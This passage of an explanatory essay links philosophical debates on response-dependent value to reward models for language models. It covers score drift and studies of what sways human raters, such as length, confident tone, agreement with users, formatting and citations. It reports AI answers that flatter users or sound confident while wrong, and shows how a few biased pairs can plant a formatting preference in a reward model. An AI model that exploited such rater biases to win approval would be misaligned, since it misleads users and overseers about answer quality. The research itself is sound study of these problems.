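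The comparison with humor may not hold for every kind of value. Johnston himself argued in *The Authority of Affect* (2001) that, in favorable conditions, our feelings let us sense certain values. On this view, someone who has never been moved by beautiful or charming things is ignorant of those values. If so, a poem's beauty might explain our response to it, much as a tomato's redness explains how it looks. Wedgwood replies in *Sensing values?* (2001) that a dispositional theory may explain Johnston's starting points equally well. In any case, it is more plausible that we sense a poem's charm than that we sense the usefulness of houseplant advice, which people establish by following the advice and seeing whether the plant recovers.

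Color and value may also differ in whether they change when people's responses do. If surgery swapped everyone's experiences of red and green overnight, many philosophers would say that grass was still green and merely looked red. A response-dependent theory is consistent with this if it defines color by people's actual responses, before the surgery. Humor seems different. López de Sa argues that if our sense of humor changed completely, *The Simpsons* would no longer be funny, because what is funny depends on people's sense of humor at the time. He calls such properties "flexible" and holds that Johnston's argument applies only to them.

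López de Sa believes that moral goodness is flexible too, but many people find this hard to accept. Simon Blackburn, whom Yates quotes, argues that if everyone came to think it permissible to mistreat animals, it would still be impermissible and people would only have become worse. Defining goodness by our actual responses avoids implying that the mistreatment would become permissible, but Peter Railton objects that it gives our responses too much authority over people who live differently. He compares "good" with "bitter", since what is bitter to one person may be sweet to another. On this view, things are good for a particular population.

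All three patterns occur in answers. If future raters came to love long answers with many headings, we might say that such answers had become better for them, at least to read. An explanation full of technical shorthand can be good for electricians and bad for their customers. But feeding iron to a plant standing in water would still be bad advice even if raters' tastes changed.

### Whether a value must explain anything to be real

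Thomas Nagel objected to the inference that goodness isn't a real property if it explains nothing about our responses. He argued that it begs the question to make explanatory necessity the test of whether values are real. López de Sa, who quotes the objection, largely accepts it. He suggests that the missing explanation may lead people to revise their intuitions about value, but acknowledges that it doesn't refute those who believe in independent values. In the houseplant example, the fact that B's advice would harm the plant is a reason not to give it, whether or not that fact influences anyone's vote.

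Nicholas Sturgeon argued that if moral facts exist, they can explain our judgments. He used Gilbert Harman's example of someone who sees children setting fire to a cat and immediately thinks that it is wrong. To imagine that it was not wrong, we have to imagine the children doing something else, such as playing with the cat, and then the person would not have reacted in the same way. The wrongness therefore seems to make a difference to the judgment. López de Sa accepts this reasoning but points out that it assumes wrongness is a real property that depends on natural facts, so it can't be used to prove this.

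The same reasoning limits what experiments on answers can show. To find out whether well-informed raters approve of A because it is good, we would have to make A worse and see whether they still approve. But we can only make it worse by changing something else, such as its diagnosis, advice or wording. If we change the diagnosis and approval falls, one person will say that the raters noticed the loss of quality. Another will say that they responded to the new diagnosis, and that "loss of quality" is just a name for the fact that such raters would now disapprove. Matched pairs can isolate the effect of an answer's length or diagnosis, at least approximately, but they can't isolate the effect of its quality.

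## Replies to the missing explanation argument and what they imply for reward scores

If Johnston's missing explanation argument is sound, someone who defines quality by the approval of suitable raters can't also say that such raters tend to approve of an answer because it is good. His critics reply that a weaker form of the explanation survives, that the argument's substitution principle is doubtful, or that a better definition of the property avoids the problem. This matters for reward models because a score also summarizes an answer's tendency to win approval, and people naturally cite a high score to explain why an answer succeeded.

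### Having a disposition and manifesting it

According to Yates, Peter Menzies and Philip Pettit argued against Johnston in 1993 that the question "Why is the tomato disposed to look red?" is ambiguous. It can be about what in the tomato gives it that disposition (the possession reading) or why the tomato actually looks red when someone sees it in suitable conditions (the manifestation reading). A similar distinction applies to sugar. A chemist explains why sugar is soluble by describing its molecules, but saying that a lump of sugar was soluble and fell into the tea can be enough to explain why it dissolved.

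Johnston's equivalence is between being red and having a disposition to look red. Menzies and Pettit argue that our ordinary explanation is about the manifestation of that disposition, so we need only say that the tomato looks red because it is red. Replacing "is red" with its equivalent gives "the tomato looks red to normal observers in normal conditions because it is disposed to look red to them in those conditions". This sentence explains one fact by a different fact, so someone can accept both it and the equivalence.

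The new explanation is thin, but it adds something. *Functionalism and The Independence Problems* (Bradley 2012) cites Donald Davidson's observation that a thing can dissolve because someone placed it in water even if it isn't water-soluble, since the water might contain acid. Calling the thing water-soluble rules out such cases. Similarly, "she chose answer A because well-informed raters tend to approve of it" rules out a slip of the finger, but it doesn't explain why well-informed raters tend to approve of that answer.

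Johnston replied in 1998 that we need the stronger explanation. According to Yates, he argued that we can sense redness only if redness explains why the tomato has the disposition, and not merely why it looks red on a given occasion. Miller disagreed in *The missing-explanation argument revisited* (2001). Yates reports that, for Miller, sensing a color requires only the weaker explanation, which a dispositional theory can supply.

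This exchange is about perception, so it applies to answers only to the extent that we perceive their qualities. Johnston's demand may apply to a poem's charm, but his reason for it doesn't extend to the usefulness of houseplant advice, and Menzies and Pettit's reply is easier to accept there.

### Whether equivalent statements can explain each other

Alexander Miller had earlier attacked the substitution principle in *Objectivity Disfigured*. As Yates describes it, Miller objects that the principle seems plausible only when two statements have the same content, but a response-dependent theory need not claim that they do.

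An invented example shows why content might matter. A machine counts the corners of flat, straight-sided shapes and drops those with three corners into a red box. Such a shape necessarily has three corners if and only if it has three sides, and we can know this a priori. Yet a shape lands in the red box because it has three corners, not because it has three sides, since the machine never counts sides. So the strong principle that the lecture notes attribute to Johnston fails, because it requires the new explanation, which cites sides, to be true as well. The weaker principle survives, because we can't know by reflection alone which feature the machine counts.

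The weaker principle still rules out any empirical explanation between facts that are equivalent both a priori and necessarily, because substituting one for the other would produce an explanation of the form "$q$ because $q$". To refute the principle, a critic has to find such an explanation. Definitions of the good as what people judge to be good are natural candidates, because their two sides clearly differ in content. But Yates doubts that anyone could know such a circular definition a priori, and if he is right, the principle doesn't apply to it.

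Miller concluded only that Johnston was still some distance from showing that the theories he attacked were false. Miller's objection is least helpful to someone who says that "good answer" simply means "answer that suitable raters would choose". This definition claims that the two phrases have the same content, which is when substituting one for the other seems most plausible.

### Johnston's later version

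Johnston also restated the argument in 1998 so that it no longer depends on replacing one statement with another inside an explanation. Carman (2009), in *What's Really Disgusting*, sets out the new version for disgust. It starts with what appears to be an ordinary explanation:

1. Animal decay is disgusting.
2. When something is disgusting, standard people in standard conditions are disposed to find it disgusting.
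3. Standard people in standard conditions are therefore disposed to find animal decay disgusting.

Suppose that "disgusting" means "disposed to appear disgusting to all appropriate subjects, actual and possible", and that we can know by reflection that standard people are appropriate subjects. Step 2 then follows from the meaning of the word, although it looks like a fact about people that we know from experience. In that case, the decay's being disgusting guarantees that people are disposed to be disgusted, but does not explain this in the way that one fact about the world explains another.

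Jussi Haukioja replied in 2006 that the explanation was never empirical and only looks that way because of how Johnston sets up the argument. If so, the dispositional definition doesn't remove any empirical explanation. One way to test this reply is to ask whether we can imagine step 2 being false. We struggle to describe a disgusting thing that no standard person would ever find disgusting, which supports Haukioja in this case. But a correct diagnosis that most raters would reject is easy to describe, so "raters tend to accept this diagnosis because it is correct" does seem to be an empirical explanation.

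Carman objects to the assumption that standard people are the appropriate subjects. Many people with good hearing and a love of music aren't moved by Elgar's cello concerto, and there is no equivalent of an eye test to settle whose response counts. The same objection applies to rating, because nobody can know by reflection alone that the contractors a developer hired are suitable raters. Even if quality consists in the approval of suitable raters, whether the contractors approve of good answers is therefore an empirical question. "The contractors chose A because it is good" could then be informative, since it would suggest that they responded to whatever would win over suitable raters.

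*The Authority of Affect* sets the missing explanation argument aside and raises other objections to dispositional theories of value. If a scene's ethereal beauty were its disposition to present ethereal beauty to us, the property would be one of its own components, which Johnston considers incoherent. A dispositional theory can avoid this circle by referring only to a feeling, but Johnston thinks it then gets disagreement wrong. If hemlock tea gives me pleasant hallucinations and does nothing to you, I conclude that the tea is pleasantly hallucinogenic for me. But if a scene strikes me as beautiful and leaves you cold, I conclude that either I was mistaken or you are missing something. Raters who disagree about headings may be like the tea drinkers, but a rater who rejects the correct diagnosis is missing something.

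### Whether dispositions cause anything

Menzies and Pettit's reply also assumes that the tomato's disposition to look red helps cause it to look red. Otherwise, "the tomato looks red because it is disposed to look red" would not be a causal explanation. *Three Theses about Dispositions* (1982), by Elizabeth Prior, Robert Pargetter and Frank Jackson, argues, according to its abstract on PhilArchive, that dispositions have a causal basis, are distinct from that basis, and are not causally active. On this view, the sugar's molecular structure and the water together cause it to dissolve, and its solubility is not a further cause.

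Yates's other argument for the same conclusion starts from David Hume's principle that a cause and its effect must be distinct existences. If a soluble lump in water is bound to dissolve, its solubility and its dissolving don't seem distinct enough to be cause and effect. *Response-Dependence Theories* raises the same doubt about color. If redness is a disposition, looking red is a manifestation of it and not a contingent effect. Yates thinks this threatens the whole approach, because the theory was supposed to let us detect these properties, but properties that cause nothing look like qualities we project onto the world.

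Bradley defends the causal role of properties defined by their effects. A statement can be true by definition and still describe a real causal connection. For example, it is true by definition that the cause of a sunburn caused it, but the sun still burned the skin. Ned Block had argued that if "dormativity" means "a property that causes sleep", the word's meaning already explains why a dormative pill brings sleep, and we have no special reason to suppose that there is also a causal connection. Bradley finds this puzzling because the definition itself includes causing sleep. Anything that fits the definition causes sleep, and we can learn only from experience whether a particular pill fits it.

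One problem for this reply is that a property which necessarily causes a certain effect conflicts with Hume's principle. Bradley accepts this and expects defenders of such properties to reject the principle. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson could also respond that the chemical in the pill, which is the basis of the disposition, is what causes sleep. The two sides still dispute whether the disposition is an additional cause, but they can agree that someone who wants to know how the pill works, or how to make a better one, has to study the basis.

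### Defining a property by what causes the response

Bradley (2011) accepts that Johnston's argument defeats response-dependence as philosophers usually formulate it, and proposes a change like the one from behaviorism to functionalism in the philosophy of mind. Behaviorists identified pain with a disposition to behave in certain ways, such as wincing, whereas functionalists identify it with the state that causes that behavior. Similarly, redness would be the property that makes things look red, rather than the disposition to look red. The explanation then becomes "the tomato is disposed to look red because it has the property that makes things look red", so the disposition no longer appears on both sides.

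The new sentence may still seem to explain very little, a worry Bradley addresses in the 2012 paper. Suppose that "pain" means "the property that causes wincing", and someone explains a patient's wince by saying that she was in pain. This implies that a state of the patient caused the wince, rather than a mad scientist controlling her muscles. It also implies that the state routinely causes wincing, which rules out a freak firing of nerves. The explanation is incomplete, but it eliminates rival explanations and shows where to look for the details.

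More detail doesn't always improve an explanation. If a conductor is annoyed because Bob coughed, but would have been just as annoyed by anyone else's cough, then "someone coughed" is the better explanation. Real pain is also less trivial than the pain in the example because it has many causes and effects, including injury, anxiety and calls for help, so someone who learns that the patient is in pain can predict much more than a wince.

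Bradley uses a method from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap to separate fact from definition. "Pain causes wincing" combines the factual claim that some property causes wincing with the definition that, if any property does, pain does. We can know the definition by reflection, but the factual claim could be false. Similarly, someone can define quality as "the property that makes answers win approval", but there may be no single such property, because one answer may win approval for its accuracy and another for its headings.

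Pettit's own account in *Response-Dependence Theories* also keeps the explanation, because it takes "red" to name a physical property that causes things to look red. Speakers settle on a common property by discounting the appearances they disagree about and looking for whatever distorted them. If "good answer" worked like this, it would matter whether raters try to resolve their disagreements. If each rater chooses alone and nobody discusses the result, the property that elicits approval might be length, and few people would accept that "good" names length.

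### What a score explains

None of these philosophers was writing about reward models, so the application to scores is an inference from their arguments. In the houseplant example, a well-fitted reward model scores answer B above answer A by 0.41 because six in ten raters choose B. The difference in scores summarizes B's tendency to win. Saying that B has this tendency because its score is higher explains no more than saying that sugar is soluble because it readily dissolves.

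The score is more useful in explaining a particular choice. When a rater picks B, B's higher score indicates that her choice fits a general pattern, which counts against certain rival explanations, such as the order in which she saw the answers. Suppose raters chose whichever answer came second 70% of the time, regardless of content. If each answer came second equally often, each would win half the comparisons, and the best-fitting score difference would be zero. A difference of 0.41 would therefore have to come from something about the answers. This inference depends on how the developer collected the data. If B had always come second, the same raters would have chosen it 70% of the time, and position alone could produce a difference of 0.85.

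With enough data, a score can also be evidence that raters' preference for an answer is not due to chance. If raters chose by tossing a coin, at least six out of ten would still choose B about 38% of the time, but at least 600 out of 1,000 would almost never do so. A developer may have only one judgment on a pair, or none, and the reward model then infers raters' tendency from judgments of similar answers. How well the score rules out chance then depends on whether those answers are similar in the ways that influence raters' choices.

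Scores for further answers to the same prompt can also help. B might have won because it is strong or because A is unusually weak. If B also scores above most other answers to the houseplant question, A's weakness doesn't fully explain the win. All of these uses resemble Bradley's treatment of pain, in that the score points to something in the answer that regularly attracts raters without identifying what it is.

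A reward score leaves out the basis of raters' disposition to choose answer B over answer A, meaning the features of B that make them tend to choose it. A model of the grounds of approval, in the sense of causes, would have to contain this basis. The difference shows when someone edits the answer. Suppose one reward model scores B 0.41 higher than A because of B's length, and another scores it 0.41 higher because of its confident tone. Both predict that 60% of raters will choose B. If an editor makes B hesitant without shortening it, the first model still predicts 60%, but the second predicts 50%. At most one of them can be right, and their identical scores for the original answer did not reveal the disagreement.

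Answer B is disposed both to win raters' approval and to receive a high score from a network, and these dispositions can have different bases. Raters may choose B because it seems expert, while the network scores it highly for its headings, which usually accompany expert-sounding answers in the training data. The score then predicts approval correctly as long as headings and apparent expertise go together. Looking inside the network would reveal the basis of the score, but only evidence about the raters could show whether their approval has the same basis.

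The basis can also vary from one answer to the next. *Response-Dependence Theories* describes a disposition as the property of having some underlying property, "maybe this, maybe that", that produces the response. Salt and sugar are both soluble, but for different chemical reasons. Similarly, two answers to the same question can get equal scores, one for being accurate and the other for being well organized. A single score can't distinguish these cases, as a model of the grounds would need to.

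The model need not represent every word that contributed to approval, because the best explanation leaves out details that made no difference. If any of fifty confident phrasings would have won the same raters' approval, "it sounds confident" is a better explanation than a list of the words in B. How much detail is useful depends on what the developer wants to change. For example, a developer who wants to prevent padding needs to know whether raters respond to the number of causes an answer covers or only to the number of words.

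Finally, Bradley's remark about the many effects of pain suggests how a score could explain more. A score fitted only to choices serves only to predict more choices. Suppose a quantity inside a reward model also predicted whether plants recover, whether botanists agree with the advice, and whether users are still satisfied a month later. Saying that an answer won because it was high in that quantity would then connect the choice to those other facts, much as saying "she is in pain" connects a wince to the other effects of pain.

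### Three definitions of drift

Drift is a growing gap between what a reward model scores highly and what is good, so its definition depends on what makes an answer good. An invented example shows how much this matters. A developer trains a language model against a reward model on questions about houseplants. Before training, ordinary raters prefer the language model's answers to a fixed set of reference answers 50% of the time, and so does a panel of raters who have time to think and know what is wrong with each plant. 80% of its diagnoses are correct. After training, ordinary raters prefer its answers 75% of the time, as the reward model predicted, but the panel prefers them only 35% of the time, and 60% of the diagnoses are correct.

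Suppose first that quality is independent of approval. Drift is then the gap between what wins approval, or a high score, and what is good. The fall in correct diagnoses is evidence of drift, although correctness is only one part of quality and no rating alone can settle the question. On this view, we can say that raters approved of an answer because it was good, and drift means that this explanation is true of fewer and fewer winning answers.

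If quality is instead the approval that specified raters would give under specified conditions, drift is the gap between that approval and the approval the developer collected. In the example, the gap has grown from zero to 40 percentage points. The reward model's own errors can add to it. If the model had predicted 90% approval, it would have been 55 points away from the panel's judgment, with 15 points due to its own error and 40 due to the difference between ordinary and well-informed raters. Predicting the ordinary raters' approval more accurately would remove only the 15 points.

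This definition is incomplete until someone specifies the raters and the conditions, and that choice also determines what counts as disagreement. Yates describes an objection by Sean Holland, who imagines two communities that each define "good" by their own fixed dispositions. They would mean different things by the word, so their apparent moral disagreements wouldn't be real. Likewise, if two developers define a good answer by different panels, each can truly say that its own model gives the better answers. Mark LeBar replies to Holland that if the other community's judgments are justified given its members' temperament, it would be chauvinistic to insist on ours. This reply is reasonable when a panel prefers shorter answers, but less so when its raters don't know what overwatering does to a plant.

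If quality is defined as what a specified panel would approve of, it can help explain why ordinary raters chose an answer, since they may have noticed what the panel would notice. But if Johnston is right, it can't explain why the panel is disposed to approve of that answer.

The remaining view is that quality is whatever present raters approve of. Only the reward model can then drift, by departing from what the raters approve of. The example contains no such drift, because the reward model predicted 75% approval and the raters gave 75%. If it had predicted 90%, it would have drifted by 15 points. Drift could also arise if raters' tastes changed while the reward model kept predicting the old ones. On this view, answers are like Johnston's tea, in that someone who dislikes a popular answer isn't missing anything, and an answer's quality can't explain why raters tend to approve of it.

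Fresh ratings from the same kind of rater can therefore rule out drift only on this last view. To rule out drift in either of the other senses, a developer also needs the specified panel's judgments or evidence that doesn't come from raters, such as whether the plants recover.

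## Finding out what moves raters

To learn which features lead raters to choose an answer, researchers have to study the raters themselves. They can look for features that correlate with approval in existing votes, change one feature and see whether raters choose differently, or compare raters' quick judgments with those of someone who has examined the answers carefully.

### Regressing choices on features

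A regression is a statistical method that estimates how much each of several features contributes to an outcome. For choices between two answers, researchers often add the features to the Bradley–Terry model. An early example is LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), an analysis of votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous language models and vote for the answer they prefer. With length as the only added feature, the equation is

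$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = s_A - s_B + \gamma z,$$

where $P$ is the chance that answer A wins, $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the overall strengths of the two language models, $z$ is the difference in length between the answers, and $\gamma$ is the coefficient for length.

Researchers usually express $z$ in standard deviations, a measure of how much the differences typically vary. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.5 and A is longer by one standard deviation. The odds that raters choose A are then $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65, times what they would be at equal length. If the two models are equally strong, A's odds rise from 1 to 1.65, and its chance of winning rises from 50% to 62%. If A would have won 73% of the time at equal length, its odds rise from 2.7 to about 4.5, and its chance of winning rises to 82%.

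These figures hold "all else equal", but a regression can control only for what someone has measured. The equation includes the strength of each model, so the length coefficient doesn't simply reflect better models writing longer answers. But a single model's longer answers may contain more useful content. LMSYS gives the example of a step-by-step explanation, which can make the answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. If the regression contains no measure of such explanations, the length coefficient includes their effect.

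Similarly, the coefficient for lists in the same data fell from 0.111 to 0.031 once the regression included length. Most of the apparent effect of lists therefore came from their appearing in longer answers. An unmeasured feature could likewise account for part of the effect of length.

Adding features does not always help, though. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), which corrects for the bias of an AI judge rather than of human raters, estimates what the judge would prefer if both answers had the same length. It treats length as a mediator, a step through which one thing affects another. Covering more possible causes of yellow leaves makes a model's answer longer, so holding length constant may remove some of the credit it deserves for the coverage.

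### Changing one feature at a time

With matched pairs, researchers change the feature themselves instead of waiting for it to vary. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a language model rewrite answers to make them longer, more technical, more structured or more agreeable. Rewriting can also change other things, such as how smooth the wording is, so the team had the model rewrite each new version again to remove the feature, and compared the two rewrites. Online participants then judged 100 pairs for each feature, with three people voting on each pair.

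If two answers differ in only one feature, that feature must explain people's choice between them. But the paper's example of added length changes more than length. It expands a short sentence about the benefits of exercise into a long one that also mentions jogging for 30 minutes a day and the stress hormone cortisol, so the long version contains more information and is harder to read.

People may also judge matched pairs differently from ordinary ones. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that isolating a feature makes it more noticeable. Their instructions also asked participants to pay close attention to content and formatting, and to justify each choice in detail. Matched pairs can therefore show that a feature can influence people, but not how much it influenced the hurried raters whose votes went into a particular dataset.

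### Comparing quick ratings with careful checks

Votes alone don't show what raters overlooked. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers mark errors in AI answers, then carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves. If crowdworkers miss more errors in one kind of answer than in another, something about the first kind probably makes errors harder to notice.

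This method requires answers that someone can check and experts whose judgment we trust. The experts here were the researchers, who knew what they were looking for and acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased. Asking people to check for errors also changes how they rate. The overall ratings of crowdworkers who had gone through a list of possible errors reflected those errors more closely than the ratings of people without the list.

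### Length

Three large analyses of votes agree that longer answers win more often. LMSYS's analysis is the oldest. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* repeated it in April 2025 with measures of tone and emojis. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, analyzed 12,652 votes on answers from models that search the web. The coefficients were as follows, with a dash where the analysis did not report one for that feature:

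| Feature | Chatbot Arena, 2024 | Chatbot Arena, 2025 | Search Arena, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 | 0.334 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 | – |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.029 | – |
| Bold type | 0.019 | 0.014 | – |
| Emojis | – | −0.004 | – |
| Number of citations | – | – | 0.209 |

If these are effects per standard deviation, a coefficient of 0.249 gives the longer answer a 56% chance of winning against an otherwise equal one, and 0.334 gives it 58%. On Search Arena, the coefficient fell to 0.156, or a 54% chance, for questions that only asked for a fact. One would expect this drop if users partly value the information in longer answers, since a factual question needs less of it. In 2023, Hosking and colleagues also found that raters preferred longer answers only until the answers became repetitive.

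In the matched pairs, however, participants preferred the shorter version. They reached a clear verdict on 89 of the pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested for length, and chose the longer version in only 33.7% of them. The margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so the preference is clear even with so few pairs. Longer text may win votes in ordinary data because it usually has more useful content, and people may dislike the extra length when it doesn't. Or people who have to read closely and explain themselves may notice padding that a casual voter would miss. The results fit both explanations, but they make it hard to believe that people simply like longer text.

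### Confident tone

The main evidence that a confident tone hides errors is from 2023 and concerns models that are now long out of date. Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to respond either in a cautious and uncertain way or authoritatively and persuasively. Crowdworkers then marked factual errors, with instructions to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. Leaving out refusals, the results were:

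| Instruction to the model | Answers with factual errors, according to the researchers | According to crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 12.5% | 7.1% |
| None | 20.3% | 4.3% |
| Assertive | 24.6% | 2.2% |

Crowdworkers reported more than half as many errors as the researchers did in cautious answers, but less than a tenth as many in assertive ones. The researchers checked only about 60 answers per instruction, so the difference between their figures for cautious answers (12.5%) and assertive ones (24.6%) could be due to chance. For assertive answers, the difference between the researchers' 24.6% and the crowdworkers' 2.2% is too large to be due to chance.

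Whether raters approve of confidence itself is less clear. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality correlated at 0.68, but Hosking and colleagues point out that people might also perceive good answers as more assertive. Changing the tone also changed the content. The cautious instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and cautious answers tended to be shorter. In one cautious answer to a user who asked how to make sloe gin, the model said it didn't know much about it and described how to make regular gin instead. A rater could reasonably give that answer a low rating for its content alone.

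More recent voting data cover cheerfulness rather than confidence. LMArena (now Arena) found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Most of that advantage apparently came from other differences between the answers or the models, because the coefficients for tone were only 0.029 for very positive and −0.026 for neutral. The effect of tone depends on the request. Very negative answers beat merely negative ones 65% of the time, which Arena attributes to users asking the chatbot to make fun of them.

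Raters also seem to penalize obvious flaws more than hidden ones. When Hosking and colleagues regressed overall ratings on errors, refusing to answer lowered the rating most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. *Style Over Substance* (2025) reports that answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Asking for a separate rating on each aspect of an answer made AI judges more accurate about facts, but it did not significantly improve crowdworkers' ratings.

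### Agreement with the user

The classic evidence that raters reward agreement comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs, and used a regression to predict the crowdworkers' choices from these comparisons.

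Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although being authoritative ranked higher in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win. No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Together, they predicted 71.3% of choices correctly on pairs that the regression had not seen, compared with about 72% for a reward model with 52 billion parameters. So a short list of features with ordinary names can predict approval about as well as a large network, at least on this dataset. (Some of the features, such as "better written", are themselves verdicts that need explaining.)

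Users are often right, and agreeing with them is then the correct response. To account for this, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model grade how far each answer endorsed the user's claim and whether the claim was valid. In HH-RLHF, raters preferred the more agreeing answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeing one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries. Among pairs whose answers differed in agreement, raters preferred the more agreeing one 59%, 59% and 52% of the time, respectively.

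The gap also depends on whether agreement was appropriate:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or personal claim | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or personal claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

These results weaken the claim that raters generally reward flattery, but they don't refute it. In Chatbot Arena, the gap was larger for invalid moral and personal claims than for valid factual ones. That may be because its voters were real users who judged replies to their own messages, whereas the HH-RLHF crowdworkers only imagined having written the requests. The comparison also doesn't control for other features of the answers, so the answers that agreed more may have won partly because they were longer or warmer.

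In Bharadwaj and colleagues' matched-pair experiment, the more agreeable version won about half of the 85 pairs on which participants reached a clear verdict. The margin of error is about 11 points, so the result is consistent with both no effect and the 59% found in the votes. Participants were also reading someone else's opinion, so they may not have cared whether the answer agreed with it.

The same applies to another experiment by Sharma and colleagues. They gave crowdworkers pairs of answers to 266 common misconceptions, in which one answer corrected the user and the other agreed as convincingly as possible. The crowdworkers, who weren't allowed to look anything up, tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize. Their mistakes show that people can prefer a persuasive falsehood even when they aren't the ones being flattered.

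### Lists, bold type and emojis

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, compared the formatting of winning and losing answers in about 50,000 Chatbot Arena votes. Lists appeared in 38.8% of winning answers and 31.7% of losing ones, bold type in 7.6% and 4.5%, and emojis in 0.7% and 0.6%. Zhang and colleagues also found that GPT-4 prefers answers with emojis and links, and they conclude that people don't share this preference. LMArena's near-zero coefficient for emojis supports this.

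Winning answers were also longer, averaging 192 words against 160, which explains part of the difference in formatting. In a regression that accounts for length, the coefficient for lists is 0.03, which corresponds to a less than 51% chance of winning. But in Bharadwaj and colleagues' matched pairs, people chose the more structured version about nine times in ten.

Both results can be right. A Bradley–Terry coefficient measures the effect of a feature relative to everything else that makes choices hard to predict, including unmeasured differences between the two answers. Two different models' answers to the same question may differ in accuracy, detail and style, so a mild liking for lists seldom decides the vote. That liking matters more when the content is nearly the same, because the answers differ in little else. The regressions are a better guide to how much formatting affected ordinary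 votes, while the matched pairs better show which format people like.

A mild preference can matter a great deal once a reward model learns from it. Zhang and colleagues removed all examples containing lists or bold type from a training set, then added a small number of pairs in which the two answers were identical except that the preferred one had the format. They tested the resulting reward models on 200 pairs that differed only in format. Without the added pairs, the reward model preferred the version with a list 51% of the time. This rose to 71.5% when the added pairs made up 0.14% of the data, and to 77.5% when they made up 0.7%. For bold type, 0.7% raised the figure from 57.5% to 88%.

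The few added pairs have such a large effect because the two answers in each pair differ only in format. The reward model can fit these pairs only by scoring format, and the rest of the training set contains no lists or bold type that might counteract this. In ordinary datasets, both preferred and rejected answers include formatting, so the same share of biased pairs would probably have less effect.

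### Citations that do not support the text

On Search Arena, answers with more citations won more often (coefficient 0.209). To test whether the citations' content mattered, Miroyan and colleagues had a language model compare each claim in about 800 conversations with the web page cited for it. The coefficient was 0.29 for citations that supported the claim and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, while citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

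Miroyan and colleagues describe their analysis as purely correlational, and the result has more than one possible explanation. The obvious one is that users take a citation as a sign of reliability without opening it. But users may also have wanted answers that make more claims, which have room for more citations of both kinds. Some of the irrelevant citations also led to pages on related subjects, which a user might still find helpful. A better test would be to replace the supporting citations in an answer with irrelevant ones without changing the text.

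The kind of source mattered too. Citing Wikipedia had a coefficient of −0.071 and citing social media had one of 0.057, which is surprising if one thinks of Wikipedia as more reliable. The coefficients don't show why users chose as they did, but Miroyan and colleagues read some of the losing answers and found that the Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question, or that the question was about recent events. In one case, the losing answer cited Wikipedia for sports news, and users had a good reason to prefer the winning answer because it had more current information from a news outlet.

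### When a driver is spurious

A spurious driver is a feature that raises approval without making the answer better. A positive coefficient doesn't show that a feature is spurious, because the feature may accompany something that does make answers better. For example, an extra paragraph makes an answer longer whether it explains how to repot a plant or only repeats the previous paragraph.

Confidence can also be informative. Suppose that 80% of confident diagnoses are right, compared with 60% of hesitant ones. A rater who knows nothing about plants sees one of each, and exactly one of them is right. The confident answer is the right one with probability

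$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.4}{0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.6} = 0.73,$$

if the two models make their mistakes independently. Choosing the confident answer is therefore a sensible policy for this rater. It becomes a bad one if a developer trains a model to sound confident regardless of whether it is right. Tone then carries no information, and a rater who still relies on it is right only half the time. The rater's habit is the same in both situations, so data on the rater's choices can't show whether the habit is a bias. That also takes data on how often confident answers are correct.

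The best evidence that a feature sways raters spuriously therefore comes from answers that have the feature without the quality it normally indicates. Padding adds length without information, and people mostly rejected it. Some answers sounded confident but contained errors, which crowdworkers mostly missed. Irrelevant citations may be another example, though there are doubts about what else those answers contained.

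This also affects how developers should use the coefficients. When LMSYS removed the estimated effects of length and formatting from its 2024 rankings, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. This correction is fair if the extra length was padding, but it penalizes GPT-4o-mini for being helpful if some of that length was useful explanation.

Some causes of approval aren't in the text. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a voting platform that corrects for loading time as well as length and formatting, because users may favor whichever answer appears faster. If fast models also tend to write short answers, a reward model given only the text may learn to reward brevity, even though users preferred those answers for their speed.

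## Testing which features a reward model relies on

A reward model can predict raters' choices well while relying on different features than the raters do. Researchers test which features its scores depend on by editing answers and comparing the scores, or by examining and altering the network's internal activity.

### Why accuracy is not enough

Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of answers and always choose the more accurate one, which is also the longer one in 90 of the pairs. A reward model that always scores the longer answer higher would match their choices 90% of the time. That would look excellent, given that the InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time. Testing the model on new pairs from the same source would give about the same result, because the more accurate answer would usually be longer in those pairs too.

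Now suppose an editor shortens the more accurate answer in every pair until it is shorter than the other, without making it less accurate. The raters still choose it, but the length-only model always chooses the other answer, so its agreement with the raters falls from 90% to zero.

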